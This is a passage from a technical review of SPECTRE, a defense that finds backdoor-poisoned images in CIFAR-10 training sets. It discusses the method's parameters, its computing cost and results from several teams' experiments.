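| QUE score (α = 4) | 24 | 6.6 | about 246 |
| Squared projection on the top direction | 25 | 0.1 | about 156 |

A score along the top direction cannot distinguish the smaller group from clean examples, so it would leave nearly 100 poisoned images in the training set, which may be enough to keep the backdoor working. The squared length treats both groups alike but separates neither well from clean examples. The QUE score gives weight to the second direction as well, because its variance is also well above 1, but gives little to the 48 directions without poison.

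Hayase and colleagues found that each of the two simple scores failed on some real representations. When 62 poisoned images each carried one of three trigger pixels, only the top direction separated them from the clean ones. The squared length failed because it included many directions in which clean examples still varied too much after whitening. In the one-pixel attack with 500 images, where the poison was widely scattered, the squared length worked well and the projection onto the top direction failed. A defender does not know in advance which case applies, so a score that handles both is useful even if it is not the best choice in either.

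Dong and colleagues had found a similar pattern outside backdoor defense. They tested the score on three kinds of data: artificial data in 128 dimensions, numerical representations of words from a Sherlock Holmes story mixed with words from Wikipedia articles, and CIFAR-10 photographs. In the photographs, they divided about 500 of 5,000 images into groups and set one pixel to a fixed value throughout each group. This is much like a trigger with several pixels, though they scored the raw pixels and trained no network. On all three kinds of data, a wide range of α values gave better rankings than either the squared length or the top direction. In the artificial data, the best α fell as the outliers spread over more directions, which fits the reasoning above. They recommended α = 4 as a rule of thumb. SPECTRE uses the same value throughout, and Hayase and colleagues report that its performance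 is not sensitive to the choice.

For the words and photographs, Dong and colleagues whitened the data with the covariance of a separate clean sample. A defender without trusted data cannot do that, so SPECTRE uses the robust estimate instead.

### Deleting and retraining

SPECTRE uses the scores only to rank examples. It has no threshold above which an example counts as poisoned, and it deletes the same number whatever the scores are, so it deletes clean images even when the class contains no poison.

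The factor of 1.5, taken from spectral signatures, matters little as long as the estimate of the number of poisoned images is about right. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of deletions in three pixel attacks, with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images. Once SPECTRE had deleted as many images as there were poisoned ones, further deletions hardly changed the share of poison removed. So in these attacks, nearly all the poison that SPECTRE could find was at the top of the ranking, and the extra deletions removed mostly clean images.

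Dividing every score by the same number, Tr(Q), doesn't change the ranking within a class, but it puts scores from different runs on a common scale. SPECTRE needs that common scale to compare values of k and to search for the target class.

Other implementations can use a different deletion rule. BackdoorBench, a public library of backdoor attacks and defenses, includes a version of SPECTRE. Its documentation, *detection_pretrain.spectre*, describes the same sequence of extracting activations, running the filter for several values of k and keeping the best. But the settings include a percentile above which the program treats an example as poisoned. This percentile fixes the share of examples flagged, so it matches the original rule only if the user sets it to flag 1.5 times the amount of poison.

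SPECTRE runs steps 3 to 7 only once for the final deletion. It does not score the remaining examples again or check the retrained network for a backdoor. The retrained network starts from random weights because the first network has already learned the trigger, and deleting the images it learned from would not undo that.

### Computing cost

The search over quadratic functions is the slowest part of the robust estimator. Implemented directly, it takes time proportional to nk⁴, where n is the number of examples and k is the number of dimensions. With 5,000 examples and 100 dimensions, that is on the order of 500 billion operations each time the filter repeats. Hayase and colleagues made the search several orders of magnitude faster by calculating only the large matrix's products with individual vectors, without building the matrix itself. Each product takes time proportional to nk², or about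 50 million operations, and the search requires only a few of them.

Calculating the QUE scores takes little computation by comparison. Dong and colleagues found the exact calculation practical at around 100 dimensions and used a faster approximation for 8,192 dimensions.

Running SPECTRE and the two older defenses for all the experiments took about 200 CPU-core hours, and training and retraining the networks took about 100 GPU hours. Hayase and colleagues did not report SPECTRE's share. For a defender with a larger model, retraining may take more compute than running the defense, since any defense that deletes examples and retrains from scratch roughly doubles the training compute.

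## What must the defender know or estimate before running it?

The defender must supply the number of poisoned examples and pick the network layer to examine. SPECTRE can choose the class to search and the number of dimensions k automatically, but the number of poisoned examples supplied influences both choices because SPECTRE makes them by running trial deletions whose size depends on it.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

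No single k works for every attack. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack with 500 poisoned images that were correctly labeled but altered with an image-generating network. For this attack, k had to be at most about 55, and SPECTRE could fail completely at 60. In another attack, 31 poisoned images each carried one of two trigger pixels, and k had to be at least 85. Le and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied spectral signatures to program code. They needed more directions at low poison rates than at high ones.

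The defender cannot see how much poison each k would remove, so SPECTRE uses the average QUE score as a substitute. For each k up to some maximum, it does the following:

1. Run the filter with k dimensions and set aside the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.
2. Calculate the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples.
3. Whiten the whole class with that covariance, including the examples set aside.
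4. Calculate the QUE score of every example and take the average.

SPECTRE keeps the value of k with the highest average. If the examples set aside were the poisoned ones, the covariance in step 2 is close to that of clean data, and the poisoned examples stand out when step 3 adds them back. If the examples set aside were clean, the poisoned ones still contribute to the covariance, and whitening hides them.

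The average QUE score equals the weighted average of the whitened variances, Σ wⱼλⱼ. In the earlier example with 50 dimensions and 5% poison, a filter that set aside all 250 poisoned images and 125 clean ones would give an average a little over 2. If k = 1 keeps only a direction with no poison signal, the filter would set aside the 375 most extreme images in that direction. This would reduce the variance of the rest to about 0.69, so the average would be 1/0.69, or about 1.4. The better k still has the higher average, but the average exceeds 1 even when the filter has found no poison signal.

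This selection worked well in the authors' comparison:

| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Share removed in the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k for each attack, chosen with knowledge of the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The worst-case figures must come from only some attacks, because SPECTRE removed none of 125 poisoned images in two of the paper's tests on other pairs of classes.

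### Finding the target class

To find the target class, SPECTRE repeats the search over k for every class, using the same assumed poison rate for each. It picks the class with the highest average QUE score at any k and deletes examples only from that class. With ten classes and k up to 100, trying every combination takes 1,000 runs of the filter, though they can all use the same trained network.

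Hayase and colleagues report that this picked the right class in every attack with a success rate above 33% before any defense. They give no figure for weaker attacks. The 33% apparently refers to test images with a single trigger mark, which would exclude some attacks that work better with several marks. In one of these, 125 deer images labeled as cars each carried one of three trigger pixels. The attack succeeded on 16% of test images with one pixel and 54% with all three, and SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images. The paper doesn't report whether SPECTRE searched the wrong class or missed the poison in the right one.

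All these tests used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. Identifying the poisoned class is probably harder with hundreds of classes, because a single clean class with heavy tails could score higher.

### Errors in the assumed amount of poison

Suppose the target class contains 5,000 clean images and 125 poisoned ones. Since SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times the assumed number, the assumption limits how well it can do even with a perfect ranking:

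| Assumed number of poisoned images | Images deleted | Poisoned images left, at least | Clean images deleted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 84 | 126 | 0 | 1 |
| 125 | 187 | 0 | 62 |
| 250 | 375 | 0 | 250 |
| 500 | 750 | 0 | 625 |

The extra half thus covers an underestimate of up to a third if the ranking is perfect. A larger underestimate may leave the backdoor working. Without a defense, Hayase and colleagues' faint striped trigger succeeded 74% of the time with 62 poisoned images and 32% of the time with 31, so 50 remaining images could be enough for a usable backdoor.

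Overestimating the number of poisoned images mainly leads to the removal of clean data. Assuming 500 poisoned images removes at least 12.5% of the clean images in the class, but that is only about 1.2% of CIFAR-10. If SPECTRE has found the right class, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. But the clean images removed are the least typical of their class, and the model may need them.

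The assumed amount of poison also affects the robust covariance estimate, because the filter's stopping rule contains the term ε log²(1/ε). Assuming 500 poisoned examples in this class sets ε to 0.10, and assuming 50 sets it to 0.01. With the higher ε, the filter allows about 2.5 times as much excess variance, so it may stop while more of the poison is still distorting the estimate.

The paper's sensitivity test, in which extra deletions made little difference, covers only a small part of this. It deleted at most twice as many images as were poisoned, which corresponds to assuming 167 poisoned images when there are 125. Assuming 500 would delete six times as many as were poisoned. The test also varied only the number of deletions, and the paper reports no test in which the robust estimator and the choices of k and class all used a wrong poison rate.

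A defender has little basis for estimating the number. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) argues that users can hardly set a cutoff without prior knowledge such as the poison rate. Le and colleagues say that how to estimate poison rates is underexplored. As a rough clue, they suggest that a model performing much better than its published baseline may have been trained on heavily poisoned data. The difference is negligible at low poison rates, so the clue does not help in the cases SPECTRE was designed for.

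### The cost of treating every class as suspect

A defender who doesn't trust the automatic choice of class can delete examples from every class. In the earlier example with 500 poisoned images, this removed 7,000 clean images instead of 250. The number of clean images lost grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, so a defender who assumed 125 poisoned images and deleted 187 from each class would remove 37% of the dataset.

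Other teams have not always used SPECTRE's own method of finding the target class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) gave SPECTRE the target class, while Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, had it delete the same share of every class. They studied FLIP, an attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) that changes only the labels of training images. They changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels so that the trained network would classify trucks with a trigger as deer.

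SPECTRE had to delete 20% of every class to catch at least 90% of the changed labels. That removed 10,000 images, 8,555 of which had correct labels. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 1.0%. Clean accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 89.5% for the undefended network and 92.6% for a network trained on correct labels.

These figures come from searching every class, so they overstate how many correctly labeled images SPECTRE as published would delete. About 1,209 of the changed labels were "deer". Given the right class and count, the original rule would delete about 1,813 images, of which as few as 604 would have correct labels. Dey and Islam say no defender knows the target class, but they don't report testing SPECTRE's procedure for identifying it.

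Some of their results do suggest that the procedure could perform poorly on this attack. In a second test, the attack aimed to make the network classify dogs as cats, and it changed 1,500 labels, 1,499 of them to "cat". Dey and Islam ranked all the images by their SPECTRE scores and deleted the top 2,728. Only 356 of these were in the "cat" class. The class made up about 13% of both the deletions and the dataset, so the ranking did not indicate which class was poisoned. Yet nearly all of those 356 images had changed labels. SPECTRE fits a separate covariance to each class, so its scores can rank images well within a class but be of little use for comparing images across classes. The target-class procedure might do better because it compares averages after a second whitening instead of individual scores.

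When Dey and Islam restricted SPECTRE to the "cat" class, it caught 83% of the changed labels but also removed 1,739 correctly labeled images. When they deleted half of every class instead, it caught 85%.

### Several target classes, or none

SPECTRE always returns exactly one class, so if an attacker poisons two, at least one backdoor remains. Hayase and colleagues tested only attacks with a single target class. A defender could retrain after the first round of deletions and search again, but SPECTRE has no rule for when to stop, because it would return a class even after all the poison was gone.

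With FLIP, poison can spread over several classes without the attacker planning it. The attack uses whichever wrong labels work best, and in the truck test 291 of the 1,500 changed labels were something other than "deer". Deleting images only from the "deer" class would leave those 291 in the training set. They might do little to maintain the backdoor, but their labels would still be wrong.

On an unpoisoned dataset, SPECTRE still picks a class and deletes images from it. If the defender assumes 500 poisoned images, it deletes 750 of the class's 5,000 clean images. That is 15% of the class but only 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so overall accuracy would probably drop only slightly. Hayase and colleagues report no test on clean data. SPECTRE deletes nothing only if the assumed number is zero, so the defender has to decide beforehand whether there is any poison.

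*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes defenses of this kind as typically having a criterion for whether a class contains separate groups, but SPECTRE only compares classes with one another. A fixed threshold on the average QUE score would be hard to set, because the average depends on how much poison the defender assumes. In one dimension, with normally distributed clean data, setting aside 375 of 5,000 images gives an average of about 1.5, and setting aside 750 gives about 1.9. A clean class could therefore score almost as high as the poisoned class in the 50-dimensional example because the defender assumed more poison.

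### Cutoffs that don't require the poison count

The alternatives that other teams have used with SPECTRE don't estimate the amount of poison. In BackdoorBench, the user chooses the percentile. Dey and Islam's 20% is the share at which SPECTRE caught 90% of the changed labels in the truck test, and to find that share they needed to know which labels were wrong. At the same share, the dog attack still succeeded 51% of the time.

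Researchers have tested automatic cutoffs with other scores. Dey and Islam scored each image by comparing its label with those of similar images, then applied Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups based on the shape of their histogram. In the dog test, this caught 95.7% of the changed labels but deleted 5,917 images, nearly four times as many as had changed labels. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal training data that adapts the share it removes. Against one attack with 25% of the data poisoned, the filter caught all the poison but deleted half the dataset, including a third of the clean examples.

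Even knowing the exact number of poisoned examples would not make up for a poor ranking. With 50% poison in the same attack, *TraceGuard* compared its filter to a cutoff set at the true poison rate. Both removed half the data, but the filter removed 92% of the poison and the cutoff only 51%.

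## What did the authors' own experiments find?

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet. In the main tests, which poisoned the "deer" class, the backdoor stopped working every time they retrained the network after running SPECTRE. Spectral signatures and activation clustering usually left the backdoor working. SPECTRE did worse on some other pairs of classes.

### How the tests worked

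The experiments used three kinds of attack. Two of them, the pixel attack and the periodic attack, mixed 500, 250 or 125 of the mislabeled trucks described earlier with the 5,000 real deer images. The trigger was a single pixel in the pixel attack and a faint striped pattern that repeated every four pixels in the periodic attack. In the third, a clean-label attack, the poisoned images did show deer.

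The pixel and periodic attacks also had split versions. The attacker divided the poisoned images into two or three groups, gave each group a different trigger, and used all the triggers together at test time. Splitting makes the poison harder to detect with spectral signatures, and combining the triggers makes up for each one appearing in fewer training images.

During training, each image was randomly flipped and shifted by up to four pixels. A trigger pixel could land in any of 162 places, about 16% of the image, so the network probably learned to respond to its color anywhere in that area. The shifts could also move the stripes by a full cycle, so the network should have recognized them in any position.

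All three defenses searched only the class that SPECTRE's procedure had identified as the target, and each deleted 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned. Limiting the search to one class helped the older methods, since spectral signatures normally deletes images from every class.

The experiments put activation clustering at a disadvantage by deleting a fixed number of images at random from the suspect cluster instead of deleting the whole cluster. If the cluster held 1,000 images and half were poisoned, deleting 750 at random would remove about 375 of the 500 poisoned images, while deleting the whole cluster would remove them all. Chen and colleagues' original version might therefore have caught more poisoned images than these results show.

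### Attacks with wrong labels

The table gives the attack success rate before any defense and after retraining with each one.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 124 |
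| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 490 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% | 245 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% | 123 |
| One striped pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% | 493 |
| One striped pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% | 248 |
| One striped pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 124 |
| Two striped patterns | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 493 |
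| Two striped patterns | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 248 |
| Two striped patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 124 |

SPECTRE's worst result, 0.4%, amounts to four of CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images of trucks being classified as deer. Deleting training examples did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. The retrained networks classified between 92.5% and 93.5% of them correctly, and Tran and colleagues got 92.7% from a similar network trained on clean data.

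An older method did about as well as SPECTRE only in the first row. The gap was widest for the striped patterns, where the attack's success rate was at least 82% with either older method and at most 0.4% with SPECTRE.

The results with two pixels were similar. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 500 poisoned images and 89% of the time with 250. In both cases it still succeeded at least 80% of the time after either older method, but at most 0.2% of the time after SPECTRE. With 125 images it succeeded only 10.6% of the time without any defense, so a defender had little to gain. That low figure is odd, because 125 images gave a success rate above 60% with either one pixel or three.

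Chance may explain some of the differences between the two older methods. The researchers trained one network on each poisoned dataset and retrained it once for each defense, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures apparently cut the three-pixel attack's success rate from 90.8% to 36.7%. But SPECTRE without its whitening step, which works much like spectral signatures, found none of those 250 images, so the drop may be due more to luck in retraining than to the defense. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence that one of the older methods works better than the other. Chance is a much less likely explanation for SPECTRE's results, because it kept the success rate at or below 0.4% in all 15 attacks.

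SPECTRE can stop an attack without removing every poisoned image. In a comparison of scoring methods on the two-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, it left 30 of them in the training set, yet the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time after retraining.

### When spectral signatures is enough

Tran and colleagues had much better results with spectral signatures, and their data give some idea of when a defender needs SPECTRE. They ran 18 attacks on the same kind of network, each with 250 poisoned images. Without a defense, 12 of the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time, and spectral signatures missed at most one poisoned image from each. The other six attacks succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, and the method missed 1 to 57 poisoned images from each. Spectral signatures thus tended to miss more poison when the network had learned the trigger less well.

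The one-pixel attack on trucks succeeded 89% of the time, so it belongs with the six weaker attacks. But spectral signatures missed 147 of its 250 poisoned images, far more than in any of the 18 earlier attacks. The target class alone can't explain this, because two of those 18 attacks labeled horses as deer, and the method missed only one poisoned image in one of them and none in the other.

The striped patterns are an exception to the rule. With 250 poisoned images, the one-pattern attack succeeded 96% of the time, and spectral signatures did nothing to stop it. Evidently, a trigger can strongly affect the network's decisions while adding little variance along the top direction. SPECTRE's whitening step addresses this situation, so it makes sense that SPECTRE had its largest advantage there.

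### Other pairs of classes

Trucks and deer look very different, and the results were less consistent for other pairs of classes. In two of those tests, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned examples. One was the deer-to-car attack, which succeeded 54% of the time without a defense.

Hayase and colleagues say in their abstract that SPECTRE can completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. This claim is true of their main tests but too strong for the other pairs, unless an attack that works more than half the time counts as unsuccessful.

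### Clean-label attacks

Wrong labels make poisoned images easier to find by eye. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) demonstrated this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by poisoning 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the whole dataset by how badly each label fitted its image. A person who checked the 300 worst matches would have found about 20 of the poisoned images, with plainly wrong labels.

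An attacker could avoid this by adding the trigger only to real deer, but the attack then works poorly because the network can learn to recognize deer without relying on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues added a trigger to 1,250 images, a quarter of those in a class, the attack reached a 50% success rate for only one of the ten classes.

They solved the problem by making the images harder to recognize before adding the trigger. One method changes the pixels slightly to make a separate network misclassify the image. The attacker can limit either the total size of the change or the change to any single value. The other method uses an image generator to blend the deer with an image from another class, but the result still looks like a deer to a person. With the first method, 75 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes.

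Hayase and colleagues tested both methods with a trigger made of a small black-and-white patch in each corner of the image. Turner and colleagues had introduced this four-corner trigger because random shifts and flips made a patch in one corner almost useless. With a patch in every corner, the shifts and flips strengthened the attack, perhaps because they made the images harder to classify and so made the trigger more useful to the network.

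A truck mislabeled as a deer differs from the real deer because the network detects both its truck features and the trigger. An altered deer has no truck features. It differs in the network's response to the trigger and in whatever the alteration did to its deer features, so one might expect it to be harder to find than a mislabeled truck.

But the attack works only if the network relies heavily on the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that during training, the network's error on the poisoned images was no higher than on clean images when the trigger was present, but stayed high when they removed it. The network therefore classified these images as "deer" mainly because of the patches. A signal with that much influence on the label should be visible in the representations, though not necessarily in the direction with the most variance.

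| Alteration | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defense | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited total change | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Limited total change | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Limited total change | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Limited change per value | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
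| Limited change per value | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Limited change per value | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Blending | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Blending | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| Blending | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE found every poisoned image in all nine attacks. With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures did equally well against both kinds of pixel change, but it did far worse with fewer. When the attacker limited the total change and used 62 images, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, and spectral signatures removed none of the poisoned images.

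Blending produced weaker attacks, succeeding only about a quarter of the time with 62 images. Turner and colleagues suggest that because blended images are blurry, the network needs only a weak association with the trigger to classify them, and that this association is too weak to override the clear features of an ordinary test image.

The researchers did not retrain the networks in these tests because the code they took from the earlier work had no function for it. This hardly matters for SPECTRE, which left no poisoned images from which a new network could learn the trigger. The lack of retraining leaves some doubt about the results for activation clustering, which removed 245 of the 250 poisoned images in one attack. The remaining five would probably have been too few to plant a backdoor.

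### What robust whitening adds

Hayase and colleagues also tested two simplified versions of SPECTRE. One skipped whitening, and the other whitened with the ordinary covariance of the whole class. Both still used the QUE score and the automatic choice of k. The table shows the share of all poisoned images that each version removed, combined across four attacks with wrong labels (one pixel, three pixels, and one or two striped patterns) and two clean-label attacks (limited total change and blending).

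| Labels | Poisoned images per attack | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 55.0% | 81.8% | 98.8% |
| Wrong | 250 | 14.3% | 54.2% | 99.0% |
| Wrong | 125 | 0.0% | 31.0% | 99.0% |
| Correct | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | 250 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Correct | 125 | 32.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

For attacks with wrong labels, the robust estimate makes the greatest difference when there is little poison. With 125 poisoned images, ordinary whitening found less than a third of them, while robust whitening found nearly all. When the attack used two striped patterns, ordinary whitening found none of the 125 and robust whitening found 124.

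Whitening with the ordinary covariance can be worse than not whitening at all. With 500 poisoned images and two striped patterns, SPECTRE caught 457 without whitening and only 407 with ordinary whitening. This fits the earlier argument that whitening with contaminated data removes the excess variance that makes the poison detectable.

For the clean-label attacks, robust estimation added very little. With 500 or 250 poisoned images, the poison was easy to find without any whitening. With 125, whitening was necessary, but the ordinary covariance did almost as well as the robust one, possibly because patches in all four corners shift the representations further than a single pixel or a faint pattern does. The poisoned images would then remain the most distant ones even after ordinary whitening had reduced the shift. In these tests, a much simpler method would have been enough against clean-label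 attacks alone, but a defender who didn't know the type of attack could not have relied on it.

### What the QUE score adds

The researchers compared scoring methods on three pixel attacks, using robust whitening in each case. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after the deletions. The constant α sets how heavily the score weights directions with high variance.

| Attack | Squared length (α = 0) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction only |
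|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With α = 4, the QUE score was best or tied for best in every row. Dong and colleagues had already recommended that value, which makes it less likely that the result comes from tuning α to these attacks.

The differences are large enough to affect whether the attack still works. In the first row, scoring along the top direction alone leaves 118 poisoned images, and an attack using 125 images with the same trigger succeeded 63% of the time. In the second row, scoring by squared length leaves 69 poisoned images and the QUE score leaves 30. An attack using 62 images with a one-pixel trigger succeeded a third of the time, so 69 could be enough for a weak backdoor, although here they are split between two different trigger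 pixels.

Still, the QUE score matters less than robust whitening. Squared length works nearly as well in the first row, and the top direction works equally well in the third. There is also less evidence for the QUE score, since it comes from only three attacks, all with pixel triggers, while the whitening comparison covers 18 attacks. The previous section showed that the automatic choice of k also mattered.

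### Limits of the experiments

All the evidence comes from one network architecture and one dataset, which has ten classes of 5,000 small images each. Other datasets could differ in how widely clean examples vary and in how many are available to estimate the covariance. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* later found that SPECTRE's accuracy depended heavily on the dataset.

The architecture may also matter. Tran and colleagues repeated their tests on a VGG network, an older design, and found that 250 poisoned images were often too few to plant the backdoor. SPECTRE's results with 250 images or fewer would matter less on such a network. It might still be useful against larger amounts of poison, since with 500 poisoned images it stopped four wrong-label attacks on the ResNet that spectral signatures did not stop.

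The researchers could have run more repetitions, since the 100 GPU hours of training amount to roughly half a day on their eight-GPU server. Repeating the tests would have shown whether SPECTRE's failures on other pairs of classes were consistent or depended on the training run.

The researchers also gave every defense the exact number of poisoned images. That makes the comparison fair, but it measures how well each method ranks images when given a number that a real defender wouldn't know. They compared SPECTRE with only two other defenses, both from 2018. They left out many others because those need a set of clean examples or work only against small triggers. But they left a comparison with STRIP to later work. STRIP is a 2019 method that mixes each image with several others and measures how uncertain the network's predictions become.

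None of the attacks was designed to defeat SPECTRE. The pixel, periodic and clean-label attacks all predate it. The split triggers are a harder test because they hide the poison from a defense that checks only one direction. Spectral signatures is such a defense, but SPECTRE checks several directions at once. An attacker who knew about SPECTRE would more likely try to distort the covariance estimate or make the poisoned representations resemble the clean ones. Hayase and colleagues also did not test the hidden trigger attacks described earlier, but named them as a subject for future research.

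## How has it performed in other teams' tests?

Tests by four other teams mostly confirm that SPECTRE finds small amounts of poison on CIFAR-10. It does much worse on datasets with many small classes, where the poison in a standard attack can outnumber the real images in the target class. Two teams also found backdoors that survived SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 even though poison made up only 10% to 13% of the target class. All four teams were comparing SPECTRE with their own defense.

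### Small amounts of poison on CIFAR-10

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. They looked for the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well, gave SPECTRE the true rate and repeated every test three times. Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset and type of network, but ran each test ten times and usually used more poison. They gave SPECTRE both the target class and the number of poisoned images.

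These tests cover more kinds of trigger than the original ones:

- BadNets and Trojan add a patch.
- Blended lays a faint pattern over the whole image, and SIG adds wavy stripes.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, BPP reduces its range of colors, and FTrojan changes its frequency components.
- Dynamic and ISSBA create a different trigger for each image.
- BAAT changes a meaningful attribute of the image, and COMBAT trains a network to generate the trigger.

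SIG, BAAT, COMBAT and the label-consistent attack described earlier poison only images with correct labels.

The table shows how much of the target class was poison and how much of that poison SPECTRE found. For the 2022 tests, it also gives the attack success rate before any defense and after retraining. Both papers give poison rates for the whole dataset, and Tamang's formula converts them to shares of the target class for attacks that change labels. The table omits attacks designed to make poisoned and clean representations look alike.

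| Attack | Share of class (2022) | Poison found (2022) | Attack success before and after (2022) | Share of class (2026) | Poison found (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.9% | 100% | 100% → 0.8% | 9.1% | 94.8% |
| Blended | 2.9% | 100% | 93.5% → 2.4% | 9.1% | 99.8% |
| Trojan | 2.9% | 100% | 99.9% → 1.7% | – | – |
| Dynamic | 2.9% | 100% | 99.3% → 4.8% | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 3% | 100% | 99.8% → 1.6% | 10% | 100% |
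| SIG | 20% | 99.0% | 80.2% → 0.8% | 10% | 99.8% |
| ISSBA | 17% | 92.8% | 100% → 1.5% | 33% | 80.4% |
| WaNet | 33% | 88.7% | 93.9% → 2.7% | 33% | 53.6% |
| BPP | – | – | – | 9.1% | 98.0% |
| BAAT | – | – | – | 10% | 97.0% |
| FTrojan | – | – | – | 33% | 95.3% |
| COMBAT | – | – | – | 50% | 37.5% |

Whenever poisoned examples made up 10% or less of the class, SPECTRE found at least 94.8% of them. In the 2022 tests, retraining brought the success rate of each of the eight attacks below 5%.

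The 2022 results also support the original claim that SPECTRE improves on spectral signatures when there is little poison. The first five attacks in the table each used 150 poisoned images. Spectral signatures did well against BadNets and Blended, but found only 18% of the poison from Trojan, 59% from the label-consistent attack and 68% from Dynamic. After retraining, those three attacks still succeeded 99.8%, 54% and 60% of the time. SPECTRE found all the poison from all five attacks in every run, so Hayase and colleagues' unrepeated results are less likely to have been luck. Against SIG, ISSBA and WaNet, which used more poison, the two methods found similar amounts.

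The false positive rates are harder to compare because each team used its own deletion rule. Qi and colleagues deleted images from the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores, rather than from a single class. They removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from each of these classes, up to half of the class. With 150 poisoned images, this rule deletes 225 images from each of five classes, or 1,125 in total. Of these, 975 are clean, which gives the 2.0% false positive rate they report for these attacks. The original rule, applied to the right class, would have deleted 75 clean images, or 0.15%.

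Against WaNet, SPECTRE's false positive rate reached 22.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. Much of this harm comes from deleting images in four unpoisoned classes, so these figures are weak evidence of how well SPECTRE ranks images.

Qi and colleagues also ran SPECTRE on unpoisoned data, which the original paper did not do. On CIFAR-10 it deleted 7.5% of the images, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.0%. If the defender assumes that 1% of the dataset is poison, Qi and colleagues' rule deletes 7.5% of the dataset, while the original rule would delete 1.5%.

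Judging by their reported rates, Yang and colleagues deleted exactly as many images as were poisoned, without the extra half that the original rule adds. In the BadNets test, for example, SPECTRE deleted 474 of the 500 poisoned images and about 26 clean ones. This leaves less room for error and may explain part of the difference in the WaNet results. Both teams poisoned the same share of the class, but Qi and colleagues could delete half of it, or about 3,700 images, while Yang and colleagues deleted 2,500. Their false positive rate of 32.9% for COMBAT must also be a misprint for 3.29%, since 2,500 deletions cannot include more than 15,000 clean images.

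### When poison outnumbers clean images

In tests by Yang and colleagues, SPECTRE found much less of the poison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 500 images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. If the attacker relabels 1% of the dataset, poison therefore makes up 50% of the target class on CIFAR-100 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

At such levels, a high true positive rate can mean little. If 83% of a class is poison and a defender deletes as many images from it as there are poisoned ones, choosing them at random would find 83% of the poison. In the table below, the share of the class that is poison is therefore also the true positive rate of random deletion.

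| Dataset | Attack | Poison, share of dataset | Poison, share of class | Poison found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BAAT | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 1% | 50% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 1% | 50% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BPP | 1% | 50% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 5% | 83% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FTrojan | 5% | 83% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ISSBA | 5% | 83% | 82.9% |
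| Tiny ImageNet | BAAT | 0.25% | 50% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 1% | 67% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 1% | 67% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BPP | 1% | 67% | 82.0% |
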